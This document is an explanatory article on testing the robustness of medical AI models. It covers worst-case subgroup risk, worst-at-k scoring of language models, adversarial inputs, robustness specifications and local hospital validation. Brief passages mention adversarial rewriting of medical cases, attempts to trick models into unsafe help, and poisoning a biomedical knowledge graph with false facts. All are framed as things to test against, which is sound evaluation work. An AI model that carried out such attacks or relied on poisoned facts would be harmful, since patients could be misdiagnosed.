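A hospital's records may not help much either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the categories available to developers.

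### The worst fraction of patients

An evaluator can also search over subsets without naming them. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers every subset above a chosen size. Let s be that size as a share of all patients, and let μ(X) be the model's expected loss on patients with features X. The worst-case risk is the mean of μ(X) over the share s of patients for whom it is highest. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

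R_s(f) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(X) − η, 0)]/s }.

The best value of η is the threshold that separates the worst share s from everyone else. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, with error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 34%. The average error is 10%. The worst 20% of patients have an error rate of 34%, and the worst 40% have a rate of (34 + 10)/2 = 22%. The formula gives the same result for the worst 40% with η = 10%, since 10 + (24/5)/0.4 = 22.

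The calculation uses the expected loss for a type of patient because using individual losses would make the result trivial. If a model is wrong on 10% of patients, the worst 10% of individual cases are those mistakes, so their error rate is always 100%.

The 2024 paper also describes the reverse calculation, in which the evaluator sets an acceptable level of performance and finds the smallest share of patients for which the model still meets it. With a limit of 20% error, the model in the example passes for every subset that includes at least about 45% of patients. This "certificate of robustness" covers only subsets that the features in X can describe. If X includes age and sex but not chest drains, the search cannot isolate patients without a drain.

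### Letting only part of the distribution shift

A search over all subsets may find a population that differs from the original in every respect at once. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) introduces a method for testing narrower changes, such as doctors ordering a blood test more often for the same kinds of patients.

The evaluator sorts the variables into three sets. C holds those whose distribution must stay the same, such as age and disease status. W holds those that may shift given C, such as whether a doctor ordered the test. V holds everything else. The joint distribution then factors as

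P(C) · P(W given C) · P(V given W, C),

and only the middle term may change. The worst-case risk is the highest mean loss in any subset that contains a share s of all patients and the same share s of patients at each value of C. Taking an equal share of each kind of patient keeps the mix of ages and diseases as it was.

For example, suppose 10 of 100 patients of the same age and disease status had the test, and the model is wrong for 30% of tested patients and 10% of untested ones, for an overall error rate of 12%. The 40 patients with the highest expected error are the 10 who had the test and any 30 who did not. This subset has a testing rate of 25% and an error rate of 15%, which is how the model might perform at a hospital that tests two and a half times as often.

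Real data have many variables, and nobody knows the expected loss for each combination, so Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it:

1. Divide the test patients into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the remaining patients, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from W and C. Call its prediction μ̂.
3. On the same patients, fit a threshold η̂(C) so that, at each value of C, a share s of patients have a predicted loss above it. Statisticians call this quantile regression.
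4. Return to the part set aside and select the patients whose predicted loss exceeds their threshold.
5. Repeat for each part, then average the losses that the first model actually had on the selected patients, with a correction if their share differs from s.

If ĥᵢ is 1 for a selected patient and 0 otherwise, and ℓᵢ is the observed loss, the estimate for N patients in equal parts simplifies to

R̂_s = (1/N) Σᵢ [ĥᵢℓᵢ/s + η̂ᵢ(1 − ĥᵢ/s)].

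The second model only chooses the patients; the score comes from their observed losses. This limits how much a somewhat inaccurate μ̂ can distort the score. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√N even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly, so evaluators can calculate ordinary confidence intervals.

They tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using records from one hospital's emergency department. The hospital ordered one laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. The worst-case subset of the first hospital's data reached a 23% testing rate when it made up 39% of the data. The accuracy estimated for that subset roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital and lay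 well within its 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two related hospitals. Accuracy is also easy to score well on here, because only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. The method also reweights patients already in the data. As Subbaswamy and colleagues note, emergency-department records cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, which involves events that never occur in an emergency department.

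### The worst of several answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. To measure this variation with worst-at-k, the evaluator collects several answers to each question, scores them, and calculates the expected lowest score among k of them. If 16 patients ask the same question, worst-at-16 is the expected score of the worst answer any of them receives.

When answers are either right or wrong, worst-at-k is the probability that all k attempts are right. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that 16 attempts are all correct is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

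That figure does not apply to every model with 90% average accuracy. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for banking software, states that the attempts must be independent and have the same chance of success on a given task. A model that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong would have both an average accuracy and an all-16 score of 90%. A model with 90% average accuracy can have an all-16 score anywhere from 19% to 90%, depending on how concentrated its failures are in particular questions.

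Failures often concentrate heavily in certain cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on business tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and completed 46.9% of tasks on all 20 attempts. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.002% of tasks on all 20 attempts. Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by success on all 20 attempts. Medical failures can also cluster. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions and found 15 questions on which more than half of the models made a high-risk error.

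The best-known medical use of worst-at-k is in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write its 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-4.1, a language model, marks each answer against criteria written for the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 model had an average score of 0.60. TechRound reported that when a model answered the same question 16 times, its worst answer could score a third below the average. For a model averaging 0.60, that would be about 0.40.

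OpenAI's more recent HealthBench results are averages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the following scores out of 100, as corrected on 22 September:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult cases) | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' uses) | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus (widely agreed criteria) | 95.5 | 95.5 |

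These scores are adjusted for answer length, so they are not directly comparable with o3's 0.60. The card gives no worst-at-k score for health, although it does use a worst-case measure for attempts to trick the model into giving unsafe help, in which the model succeeds only if it resists all n attacks allowed. Without a similar figure for HealthBench, readers cannot tell whether the least reliable answers improved along with the average.

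Even the average scores depend on who runs the test. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applied the same length adjustment and gave GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, about 8 points above OpenAI's figure. This difference is more than twice Astra's lead over Sol.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed worst-at-k results. Six models each answered 60 clinical questions 10 times. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 when k was between 1 and 3, but about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Qwen3's scores fell by two thirds. MedGPT did best, but its score still fell by about a third. The lead author's company makes MedGPT, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own, so the size of the declines is more informative than the ranking.

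Evaluators don't always use the worst-case figure even when they have the data for it. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration tasks, runs each task three times and treats success on all three as the meaningful measure of reliability, because such work has to succeed on every case. *InclusionMed* (2026) averages the three outcomes when it reports results on the same benchmark, so a model that succeeds in one of three attempts gets a third of the credit.

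A model can, however, be consistently wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt wordings for 77 of 200 medical exam questions. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) separates consistency from correctness by reporting both the share of cases a model gets right every time and the share in which it gives the same verdict every time. The difference between them is the share of cases in which the model gives the same wrong verdict every time.

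### The worst permitted input

Adversarial robustness concerns changes to the input. The evaluator defines a set N(x) of altered versions of x that should not change the correct answer. For an image, N(x) might include every version in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. For a clinical question, it might include rewordings that leave the medical facts intact. A model is adversarially robust on a case if it gives the right answer for every version in N(x). The adversarial risk is the expected loss when each patient's input takes the most damaging permitted form:

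R_adv(f) = E[max over x′ in N(X) of L(Y, f(x′))].

An adversarial test is stricter than a perturbation test that adds random noise and reports average performance, because it searches for the one change that causes a failure, which random noise may miss. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, for example, used an automated attacker to rewrite medical cases. An evaluator can rarely try every permitted version, so the failures found give only a lower limit on the adversarial risk, and a search that finds none may have been too weak.

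### Implausible worst cases

The worst distribution in a set may never occur in any hospital. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes this criticism of the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, arguing that even a moderate subset size can produce an implausible distribution. In the example of 100 patients above, the worst 10 are the ones who had the blood test. A score for that subset measures performance at a hospital that tests everyone, although the original hospital tested one patient in ten.

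The 2022 paper's remedy is to describe the shift with a few parameters and limit their range. An evaluator might, for instance, let the odds of ordering a test rise to no more than double. Clinicians can then examine the resulting worst case and ask for tighter limits if it looks unrealistic. This makes the result more useful, but also dependent on what the experts consider plausible. Subbaswamy and colleagues could partly check whether their subsets were realistic by comparing the testing rate in each with the rate at a real hospital.

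The criticism has less force against worst-group scores, which don't require imagining a new distribution. The patients without chest drains, for example, were real people in an ordinary test set.

### Small groups and noisy estimates

Small groups give imprecise results. The hip-fracture test set included only 38 subtle fractures, so a measured sensitivity of about 90% is compatible with a true value from roughly 76% to 96%.

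Reporting only the lowest score can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the evaluator tests 50 patients from each. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 82%. An evaluator who reports only that group would report a weakness that doesn't exist. The same effect lowers worst-at-k scores. If marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 16 will average about 9 points below the mean, even if all the answers are equally good.

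*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) had this difficulty with real patient data. Its performance estimates for some subpopulations were imprecise, and the researchers may have had too few cases to detect real differences. For the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the variance grows roughly with 1/s², where s is the size of the subset, so halving s can require about four times as much data for the same precision.

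Noise in small groups is a good reason to report confidence intervals and collect more data from those groups. It is a weaker reason to rely on the average, because a large failure can be clear even in a small group. In the example of models A and B, the difference in worst-group accuracy (60% versus 85%, among 100 patients) is about four times its standard error. The difference in average accuracy (91.5% versus 89.5%, among 1,000 patients) is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the two models' results are treated as independent.

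Synthetic data may also help. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that estimates from generated test cases had smaller worst-case errors than estimates from the limited real test data. But a generator is itself trained on real cases, and one trained on few patients without chest drains may produce unrealistic examples of them.

### The cost to the average

Training a model for its worst group need not make it worse for everyone else, as Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group. At first this failed, because large networks can fit their training data perfectly. Training loss then falls almost to zero in every group, even those where the network will do badly on new data. With stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data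 too closely, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy remained high.

Results with patient records were less encouraging. The 2021 comparison found that no method consistently improved average, worst-group or group-by-group performance over ordinary training on all the data. Developers therefore cannot assume that training for the worst group will fix a weakness revealed by a worst-group test. They may need better labels, more cases from that group or a restriction on the model's use.

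A low score may also reflect a harder task. The 2021 paper notes that the best achievable performance can differ between groups, so a model might do worst in a group where no model could do much better. One answer is to compare the model with existing practice on the same patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score that doctors already use, on the subsets where the model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate at every subset size they tried.

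Someone still has to decide how much average performance to give up. A weighted average can make that decision explicit if clinicians agree on how harmful different mistakes are. Wang and colleagues weighted their clinical criteria from 1 to 5 by risk, so the most dangerous failures counted five times as much as the least dangerous. With weights of 2 for the small group and 1 for the large one, model B would score 89.1% and model A 88.6%.

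## The case for testing against a written specification

Weighting mistakes by their harm requires clinicians to decide before a test which failures matter most. Xian and colleagues would plan the whole evaluation around such priorities. Developers would first write a robustness specification, a list of the conditions under which a model must keep its performance on a specific task. They would then test the model under those conditions, starting with the ones that matter most in the clinic. A tool that drafts MRI reports and a chatbot that helps patients choose medicines would need different tests, even if both used the same foundation model.

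The idea comes from software engineering, where teams that cannot run every possible test run the most important ones first. Such choices are harder to avoid with foundation models because one model has so many possible uses. Xian and colleagues argue that it is efficient and sufficient to protect performance against the kinds of degradation commonly expected in use. They give no formula for ranking those kinds, but a team might estimate how often each occurs and how much harm a resulting failure would do, multiply the two, and test the highest-scoring kinds first.

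### What a specification contains

Each part of a specification combines a degradation mechanism with a metric to protect. The mechanism is a change that might harm performance, such as a new scanner or a misspelt drug name. The metric depends on the task. For diagnostic support, Xian and colleagues suggest accuracy in the worst demographic subgroup, or the gap between subgroups. For reports on medical images, they suggest average performance on data that include distorted images and anatomical variation. For summaries of clinical notes, a common metric is faithfulness, meaning whether the facts in the summary match those in the notes. A specification can therefore include both average-case and worst-case metrics, and its writers have to say which applies to each task.

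Explaining exactly how a mechanism damages a metric can take a lot of work, and it may be impossible for a hospital that cannot inspect the model or its training history. A specification test doesn't require that explanation, because the evaluator only applies the specified change and measures its effect on the metric.

Few developers publish tests of this kind. The percentages in the survey by Xian and colleagues are consistent with a total of 51 models, so they can be converted into approximate counts.

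| Evidence of robustness | Share of models | Models, if the total is 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% | 17 |
| No robustness assessment | 31.4% | 16 |
| Data from external sites | 9.8% | 5 |
| Shifted data | 5.9% | 3 |
| Synthetic data | 3.9% | 2 |

Some models had more than one kind of test. Developers may also have run tests they did not publish, so the survey is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of all the testing developers do.

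### Kinds of robustness

Xian and colleagues sort 17 robustness concepts into three groups. The theoretical group covers general distinctions, such as natural variation versus deliberate attack. The engineering group covers whether a problem enters the system during development or use, and in one component or several. The application group covers what varies in medical practice. The groups overlap, since a new scanner is both a natural variation and a problem that arises in use. The application group is the most useful for writing a specification because it identifies what an evaluator should change. Six of its concepts lead to clearly different tests.

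| Kind of robustness | What varies | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Group | The patients' subgroup | Compare the age bands with the best and worst performance |
| Instance | Details of one case that should not affect the answer | Reword a patient's history and compare the diagnoses |
| Longitudinal | The date | Score the model separately on each later year |
| Knowledge | Medical facts the model has learned or looks up | Replace one drug name with another in the source text |
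| Vendor | The maker of the equipment, or its protocol | Compare scans from different manufacturers |
| Uncertainty-aware | Missing or ambiguous information | Show a chest X-ray and ask about a knee injury |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might be equally accurate in every age group but change its diagnosis of a patient when a doctor rewords the notes. Instance robustness matters most when every case in a task must meet a minimum standard.

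Knowledge robustness can fail without any change in the patients or scanners. Xian and colleagues cite an attack that used false information about biomedical entities to corrupt a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts. If a model relies on that graph, testing it on patients from another hospital might not expose the damage. A more direct test would give the model a false patient history or a negated scientific finding and measure how much its answers change.

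Tests of how a model handles uncertainty need a different metric. Some uncertainty is inherent in the data, and an evaluator can test its effects by rewording prompts. Other uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as in the knee example, where the model should say that a chest X-ray cannot answer the question. Diagnostic accuracy cannot measure this, so the evaluator has to count appropriate refusals. Xian and colleagues add that current robustness tests do not include the realistic uncertainty that doctors often face.

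### Distance-bounded and priority-based tests

Adversarial tests often define the permitted inputs by their distance from the original:

N(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}.

For text, d may be the edit distance, which is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into another. For images, it may be the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The rule is precise, and a search of the permitted set may find a weakness nobody had thought of.

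Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a change affects clinical meaning. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" takes one edit and multiplies the dose by ten, while replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" doesn't change the meaning, though it takes many edits.

Images have the same problem. In a scan of 512 by 512 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.05 produces a Euclidean distance of 25.6 and would rarely affect a diagnosis. Erasing a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 0.5 produces a distance of only 5. A distance limit large enough to allow the brightening would also allow the erasure, which would make the original label wrong.

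A priority-based test starts with a list T of realistic changes:

N(x) = {t(x) : t in T}.

For text, Xian and colleagues would prioritise typing errors and distracting medical details over random strings of characters. For images, they would prioritise common scanner artefacts and differences in the shape or orientation of organs over arbitrary pixel changes. They stress that the two approaches overlap and are compatible. A misspelled drug name, for example, is both realistic and a small edit, so an evaluator could search for the misspelling that does the most damage. The case for a distance-bounded search is stronger where someone may attack the system, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the changes that developers expect.

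### Three lines turned into tests

Xian and colleagues offer two example specifications, a nine-line one for a chatbot that prepares requests for over-the-counter medicines and a ten-line one for a "copilot" that writes reports from MRI scans. Some lines concern medicine, such as drug interactions and the order in which signs of disease appear, while others could apply to almost any language model, such as paraphrased instructions and off-topic requests. The specifications also limit conversations to 12 turns for the chatbot and 15 for the copilot.

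These lines list conditions but no pass marks. The table turns three of the conditions into measurable tests. The test designs and numbers are illustrative, and a real team would need clinicians to set them.

| Line in the specification | Input change | Metric | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug interactions and patient history (chatbot) | Take 300 safe requests and add an interacting drug to each history, such as warfarin, a blood thinner, for a patient who wants ibuprofen | Altered requests approved without a warning, and original requests approved | None of the altered requests and at least 95% of the originals |
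| Scans from the top four vendors (copilot) | Change the vendor while keeping patients' ages and diagnoses similar | RadGraph F1, which compares the medical findings, and the relations between them, in the model's report and a radiologist's | No vendor below 0.50, or more than 0.03 below the best vendor |
| Common imaging artefacts (copilot) | Add three levels of motion blur to clear scans | Reports with a clinically important error, and scans refused | At most 2 percentage points more errors, and refusal of at most 5% of the scans that radiologists can still read |

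In the drug-interaction test, the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen should change when the patient also takes warfarin. A chatbot that approved ibuprofen in both cases would be consistent but dangerous. A specification therefore has to define which changes to the input should alter the output and which should not.

Xian and colleagues expect each part of a specification to yield a few quantitative tests "with guarantees". For the drug-interaction test, the guarantee could be an upper limit on the rate of missed interactions. A chatbot that missed 1% of interactions would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent requests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If a chatbot made no mistakes, we could therefore be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 1%, but only for requests like those in the test.

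The limit on refusals matters because the example specification allows the copilot to refuse scans of very poor quality. Without a limit, a model could pass by refusing every difficult scan.

The vendor test depends on comparable groups of patients. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that subsets chosen for one feature may differ unexpectedly in another, and says that the mix of slide scanners should not depend on patients' ages. Similarly, if one vendor's MRI scans come mainly from older patients, a difference in scores may reflect age instead of equipment. RadGraph F1 comes from work on chest X-ray reports, so a team would first have to check that it works for MRI.

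### Why equally accurate models can behave differently

A good score on familiar data cannot replace these tests, because many different models can get the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models with similar performance on held-out data from the development distribution. These models have nearly the same risk on that distribution, R(f; P), but may have very different risks where hospitals use them, R(f; Q).

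Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. Suppose one forecaster estimates β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another estimates β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. More early data of the same kind would not show which pair is right, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

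D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in medical images. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, but their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

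The evidence from ten skin-condition models was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain the variation for one of these types (p = 0.29) and was a less likely explanation for another (p = 0.03). The researchers called these results exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in genetics when they built 1,000 scores that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's DNA. Many genetic variants occur together, so a score can use one or another with little effect on its accuracy in the original population. The scores performed similarly in a British test group, but their performance varied much more among non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so a score's rank in the British group was little help in choosing one that would work elsewhere.

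In the pneumonia study, the hospital shortcut improved the score on familiar data, so ordinary training favoured it. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model without the shortcut might score just as well as one with it, and training does not favour either. Adding the right requirement could therefore improve behaviour in use without lowering accuracy on familiar data.

Pretrained models with similar test scores can still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language foundation model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task, but their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied widely, with correlations with US employment figures ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. The random starting values used in both pretraining and fine-tuning affected this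 reliance. A hospital that adapts a published encoder gets the result of only one pretraining run, and each later adaptation may introduce new differences. If one fine-tuned model passes a specification, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next version will pass, even if the developer uses the same training procedure.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a stated expectation about a model's behaviour. A stratified test compares the model's performance across groups of patients. A shifted test measures average performance after a specific change in the data, such as a new camera. A contrastive test compares the outputs for altered versions of the same case, as the drug-interaction test does. Evaluators can use a robustness specification to decide which of these tests to build.

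### Testing one causal link at a time

A related approach starts with a diagram of how the data arise. The team draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, marks the links that may differ between settings, and tests whether the model's behaviour stays the same when one of those links changes. Xian and colleagues call this interventional robustness. The diagrams that Castro and colleagues recommend for medical imaging are a practical way to plan such a test.

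The team must first decide whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. One way to tell is to ask whether the label could have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour could have been, because the radiologist drew it by looking at the scan. A biopsy result could not, because the pathologist examined tissue. When the label Y comes from a biopsy, the arrows run from the disease to the patient's anatomy Z, and from the anatomy to the image X. The joint distribution in setting D is then

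P_D(Y) · P_D(Z given Y) · P_D(X given Z).

Prevalence shift changes the first term. Manifestation shift, Castro and colleagues' name for a change in how the disease affects the anatomy, changes the second. Acquisition shift changes the third. When the label comes from the image itself, the relationship between image and label can also change, because hospitals may follow different rules for labelling the same scan. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for this without assumptions about how the rules differ, and the team may have to relabel some of the data.

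Their example of prostate cancer shows why the links matter. Suppose the development data come from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and mostly from younger patients, while the clinic uses 1.5-tesla scanners and has older patients. The model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer risk. Comparing its accuracy in the two settings would mix the effect of the scanner with the effect of age. A cleaner test would scan the same patients on both machines and compare the predictions:

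f(x at 3 tesla) ≈ f(x at 1.5 tesla).

Scanning the same patient on two scanners is an intervention in the causal sense, because the evaluator changes only the scanner. The weaker scanner may record less detail, so the two predictions need not match exactly, and the specification should state how large a difference is acceptable. Scanning every patient twice is expensive. Software can imitate the lower-quality image instead, but an inaccurate imitation makes the test less reliable.

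### Finding out what to test

The people who write a specification may not know which features of their data could become shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that ranks the candidates before anyone trains the clinical model. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, computes two quantities for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image.

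Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y. It is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On the adjusted scale that the researchers use, 0 means that the attribute reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that it gives the label away completely. Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image or text. The researchers train a separate network to predict A, apply it to cases held out of its training, and compute the mutual information between the true and predicted values.

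An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it helps predict the disease and can be detected in the model's input. If the disease causes the features seen in the image, the researchers train a separate attribute predictor for patients with each diagnosis. Otherwise, the predictor might guess an attribute such as age by recognising a disease that is common among older patients.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, where the task was to separate malignant from benign conditions.

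| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could still detect each image's original height after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. This is probably because the original height varies with the camera or clinic, which leaves other traces in the picture. A team that tested only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the strongest candidates. A specification for this dataset should include tests across cameras and clinics.

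In a set of 5,201 passages from medical records, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks on stigmatising language. In intensive-care data, a missing temperature reading was one of the obvious possible shortcuts.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm attributes with utility scores near 0.05 could do. They added an artificial marker that was always detectable and adjusted how well it predicted the label. After training, they reversed the relation in the test set, so the marker pointed to the wrong answer. At the utility they observed for the strongest attributes in the skin data, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They describe this as an approximate upper bound. Real attributes are harder to detect than the marker, and the relation would reverse completely at few hospitals.

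In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method using datasets with known artefacts and hundreds of trained models. They reported that their screening reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts.

A highly ranked attribute could be a shortcut, but a particular model may not use it, so a high ranking is a reason to run a test. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* quotes Mathias Unberath, a senior researcher on the project, as saying that developers have little control over which features a model uses. The ranking also cannot separate shortcuts from legitimate medical evidence. For example, age may be a real risk factor, so experts still have to judge each attribute.

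### Failures nobody listed

The obvious objection to a specification is that it covers only the problems its writers thought of. A team writing one for a pneumothorax detector might not have included chest drains before researchers found that models used them as a shortcut.

G-AUDIT helps only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute. Drenkow and colleagues say G-AUDIT would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but it would have needed drain labels, which a radiologist had to add by hand in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

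Xian and colleagues reply that developers can add lines to a specification as a model gains abilities or as risk assessments change, and that users can report failures in a format based on the specification. These reports would then lead to new tests. This is a reasonable way to learn from failures that users notice, but some patients will already have been exposed to them. It works less well for silent errors, such as a missed diagnosis that nobody traces back to the model.

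A model may also fail on a combination of conditions that it handles separately. For example, it may cope with blurred scans and with scans from a new vendor, but fail on blurred scans from the new vendor. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and few teams could test them all thoroughly. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that several mechanisms can affect a task at once. Data from a new hospital contain real combinations, including some that nobody listed, so evaluators can use an external test to find additions to a specification. They can also use the specification to help explain a poor external result, by changing one condition at a time.

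### Incomplete causal diagrams

One objection to causal tests is that researchers rarely know the full causal diagram, which Xian and colleagues give as a reason to prefer a list of priorities. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) also notes that developers of machine learning for medical imaging do not commonly use causal analysis. The direction of an arrow in the diagram can also be unclear. If software extracts a label from a radiologist's report, the image seems to cause the label, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

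Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption too, because it implies that one variable has no direct effect on another. Castro and colleagues accept that identifying the right assumptions is "the real challenge", but they argue that a diagram lets other researchers see those assumptions and dispute them.

The objection is weaker for a narrow test than for a full causal analysis. To find out whether a scanner affects a prediction, a team can scan the same patients on two machines a short time apart. The team must assume that the disease does not change between scans, but it does not need to know every cause of the disease.

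### Who sets the standard

Developers who write their own specifications can make them easy to pass. The MRI example covers the "top-four vendors" and "common" artefacts, which leaves out hospitals that use another vendor's scanner and lets the developer decide which artefacts count as common. Both examples describe the product as "extensively tested", which doesn't specify how many cases were tested.

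Xian and colleagues answer that whoever writes a specification should seek endorsement from the wider research community and consider the permitted tasks and intended users. They also want regulators to use specifications when setting numerical risk limits, since current rules contain too little detail for particular medical uses. Independent testers could also take part. These safeguards would make it harder to choose convenient conditions, but they depend on institutions agreeing on standards and enforcing them. The article is a proposal and presents no trial of whether models that pass a specification fail less often in practice.

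Even a lenient specification gives buyers something to check. An average over several datasets may not reveal which scanners produced the images. A hospital with a scanner from a fifth vendor can see from the written list that the developer makes no claim about that scanner, and can ask for a test on its own scans before buying the copilot.

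## The case for testing at each hospital, before and after adoption

Local validation means testing a model on the patients and systems of the institution that will use it, such as trying the copilot on a hospital's own scans. External validation also uses data from outside the developer's institution, but those data usually come from wherever the developer could get them. Supporters of local validation argue that a model's performance depends on where and when it is used. If they are right, a good result at one hospital is not enough to show that the model will work at another.

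### Why results differ between hospitals

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, should be tested at each hospital before and after adoption. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure them differently, and both the patients and the measurements change over time.

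One example is a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range where the result for a new group should fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied even more. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, about 65 occurred overall, and the interval for a new group ran from 23 to 189. A hospital that knew only the pooled results could not tell whether the model would greatly overestimate or underestimate deaths among its own patients.

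Measurements can depend on who takes them. In a study of ovarian tumours with 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that clinicians who reported high rates had asked about hormonal therapy more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about its definition. Van Calster and colleagues warn that more careful measurements can also make a model perform worse, because it learned from less careful measurements.

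EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows how a model's calibration can worsen over time. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. But its predicted risks became much too high. At the start of that period, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, almost three times the actual rate of 2.8%.

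Hospital policies can also affect whether a model works. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine that hospital A builds a model to identify patients at high risk of a contagious bowel infection. The model works well there but fails at hospital B, because only A has a programme to control the use of antibiotics. They argue that A should keep using the model, since its failure at B does not affect A's patients. They also argue that demanding one set of rules for every hospital often produces models that are mediocre or poor at many sites. The hospitals are hypothetical, so the example shows how a useful model could fail elsewhere but not how often this happens.

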